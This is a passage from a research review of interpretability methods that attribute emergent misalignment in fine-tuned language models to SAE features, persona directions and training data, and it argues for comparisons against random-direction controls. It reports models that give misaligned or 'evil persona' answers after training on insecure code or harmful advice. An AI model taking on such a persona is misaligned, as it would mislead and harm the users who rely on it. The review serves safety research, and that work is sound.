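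A feature that activates selectively for a token doesn't necessarily affect the model's prediction of that token. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) labelled SAE features in two small Pythia models with the next token that was most overrepresented when the feature was active. All 16 null features, which included random directions and scrambled features, failed the labelling test. Removing a feature's contribution made the model worse at predicting the labelled token in particular for 45% of the strongly labelled features, compared with 0.5% of equally active control features.

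The chosen features clearly beat a demanding control, but fewer than half of the labels had the expected effect. The removal test may have missed some real effects. Still, there is little reason to expect better results for labels such as "sycophantic praise" or "evil persona", which are much more complex than a next token. An attribution that relies on such a label is unreliable if the label is wrong.

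Researchers who pick the top feature from thousands should also compare it with the top feature under shuffled labels. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) did this for the difference in activation between two groups of prompts. The largest difference, 31.55, belonged to the feature in 15th place on the study's main ranking, while the feature in first place had a difference of 11.87. If 31.55 exceeds the largest differences under shuffled labels, some feature distinguishes the groups. Validating the top-ranked feature would require its own difference to exceed them too.

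### How small a push changes the output

Gradients describe only the effect of very small pushes to a model's activations, and models often hardly react to small pushes. One explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and it has to suppress the resulting noise. A random push would resemble that noise, so it should need to be larger than a push along a direction the model uses before the output changes. If so, researchers could recognize meaningful directions by the size of push at which the output begins to change, without naming them first.

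Researchers compared random directions with difference-in-means directions from English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell and male to female in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 1.7B. They rotated activations at an early layer without changing their length and measured how far the activations moved at the second-to-last layer. The models responded to much smaller rotations towards the difference-in-means directions than towards random ones. SAE features mostly behaved like the random directions, which fits the mixed results for SAE features in GPT-2.

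The control was fairly strict, since each random direction was the difference between two real activations. But the chosen directions were differences between averages over 30 prompts, and averaging removes much of what is specific to individual prompts. The difference between the averages of two random groups of 30 prompts would be a closer match. The chosen concepts were also large and obvious, so we don't yet know whether directions for honesty or a persona would pass the same test.

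This result also makes low attributions harder to interpret. If a model suppresses small pushes, the gradient along a direction can be close to zero even though a larger push would change the output a lot. A chosen direction could therefore tie with random ones on attribution and still beat them easily at steering. Comparing A(u) with the effects of a few pushes of increasing size would reveal this.

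### Attributing the effects of fine-tuning

Researchers also use persona directions to describe how fine-tuning changes a model. They subtract the original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's and measure how much of the difference lies along the direction. Drake and Eberstadt did this for models fine-tuned on code with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights. Across five training seeds, training on insecure code moved the activations by about 8 units along the persona direction, while training on secure code moved them by 0.2 to 0.4 units, which is indistinguishable from zero.

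They caution against comparing such raw figures between training methods. Full fine-tuning moved the activations about twice as far in total as LoRA did, so it can produce a larger shift along any direction. For example, a total shift of 20 units with a cosine of 0.4 and one of 40 units with a cosine of 0.2 both give 8 units along the direction. Dividing by the total shift leaves the cosine, which researchers can compare with the cosines of random directions. The secure code is a good control for the general effects of training on code, but it changes the training data while keeping the direction the same.

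*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) built subspaces from the activation changes on training prompts. It then tested whether the share of a new prompt's activation inside a subspace predicted how well that subspace could reconstruct the activation change on that prompt. When the same number of random vectors replaced the activation changes, the share usually predicted almost nothing. The subspaces built from activation changes aren't labelled as personas, so the comparison supports a claim about shared changes rather than about a persona.

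Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for SAE features whose average activation differed most between models trained on harmful advice and models trained on good advice. They picked about 30 features per model from the 200 largest increases and 200 largest decreases for each topic, choosing those whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment, such as jailbreaks, manipulation or sarcasm. In three of the models, they steered with 50 random features from the same pool of strongly shifted features as a control.

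| Model | Misaligned answers, picked features | Misaligned answers, random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

Each figure is the average of the features' best results at strengths that left at least 90% of answers coherent. A permutation test gave p < 0.001. The picked features had some advantage because Vetter and colleagues tried extra strengths for promising ones, but this is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

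The control is strict because the random features had also shifted strongly during the harmful training. Steering with them had weak effects, so a large shift alone doesn't mean that a feature causes misalignment. Among the chosen features, too, the size of the shift didn't predict the effect of steering. The experiment is good evidence for choosing features by their descriptions, and it is also evidence against treating the attribution score as a measure of cause.

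### Attributing single training examples

Attribution can also run from a persona direction back to the training data. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, start from influence functions, which estimate how a little extra weight on one training example z would change some measure φ of the model's behaviour:

I(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the training loss, H is the matrix of its second derivatives, and the gradients are with respect to the model's weights. Kowal and colleagues replace φ with the reading along a persona vector, v·a, where a is the activation on a test prompt. The score then estimates how much the example would raise that reading.

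The calculation is slow, so they simplify it. If H and the matrix that links activations on the test prompt to activations on the training example are both set to the identity, what remains is −v·∇L, with the gradient now taken with respect to the activation. This is the component along v of the change that would make the training answer more likely. Replacing that change with the difference between two activations gives

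v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

which is the projection difference that Anthropic used to rank conversations. Leaving out the second term gives a still simpler score, the vector filter. Suppose that one training answer has a reading of 5 where the model's own answer has 4, and another has a reading of 3 where the model's own has −1. The filter ranks the first example higher, but the projection difference ranks the second higher (4 against 1), since the model has more to learn from it.

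On 1,000 examples, the filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142 seconds and the full calculation 1,170 seconds. Kowal and colleagues tested the scores by removing the top-ranked examples from datasets that were half harmful, then retraining. The full calculation worked best, and the filter sometimes failed completely on wrong answers to math problems. But the filter did best on an ordinary set of conversations. A model trained on only the 5% of examples it ranked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them, and had an evil score of 0.8 instead of about 2.3.

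These results show that the rankings are useful, but they were compared with influence functions and with one another, not with random directions. Harmful and harmless answers probably differ in length and style as well as intent, and random directions can separate such groups surprisingly well, as they did in Al Zami and colleagues' tests of lie detectors. Anthropic's rankings still worked after a language model had removed the examples that openly showed the trait, which makes it less likely that the rankings simply matched content.

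Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 features that could induce misalignment. Training a model on a feature's top 1,000 documents increased that feature's activation for 21 of the 23. However, training a chat model on any raw web text might increase the activation of many of these features, so the effect may not be specific to the chosen documents. Measuring the same activations after training on random documents, or on another feature's documents, would show whether it is.

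They did use random documents to test misalignment itself. Training on the human-written documents didn't produce coherent misalignment however they were selected, so a language model wrote new questions and answers based on them. Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.42% of the time after training on questions and answers based on attributed documents, compared with 3.96% for random documents. For Gemma 2, the figures were 6.25% and 3.75%, so random documents led to 60% as many misaligned answers as attributed ones. A language model had also scored the attributed documents for misalignment and kept the highest-scoring ones, so the feature alone didn't determine which were used.

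| Study | What it attributes to the directions | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Drake and Eberstadt | Changes from fine-tuning | Training on secure code |
| *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* | Changes from fine-tuning, to unnamed subspaces | Equally many random vectors |
| Vetter and colleagues | Changes from fine-tuning | Random features, for steering only |
| Vetter and colleagues | Web documents | Random documents |
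| Kowal and colleagues | Training examples | Other attribution methods |
| Anthropic | Training examples | Random examples |

None of these comparisons ranks a named persona direction's attribution score among those of random directions. Nadaf's gradient measurement included a random direction, but every real text, even harmless chat, scored higher.

Researchers already have the activations for every training example, so they could make the missing comparison by scoring the examples along 999 sign-flipped or unrelated-concept directions, which would take little more time than scoring them along one. Where they know which examples are harmful, they could use the scores to compare how accurately each direction identifies those examples, without retraining a model. They would need to retrain only for the persona direction and a few of the random directions that did best.
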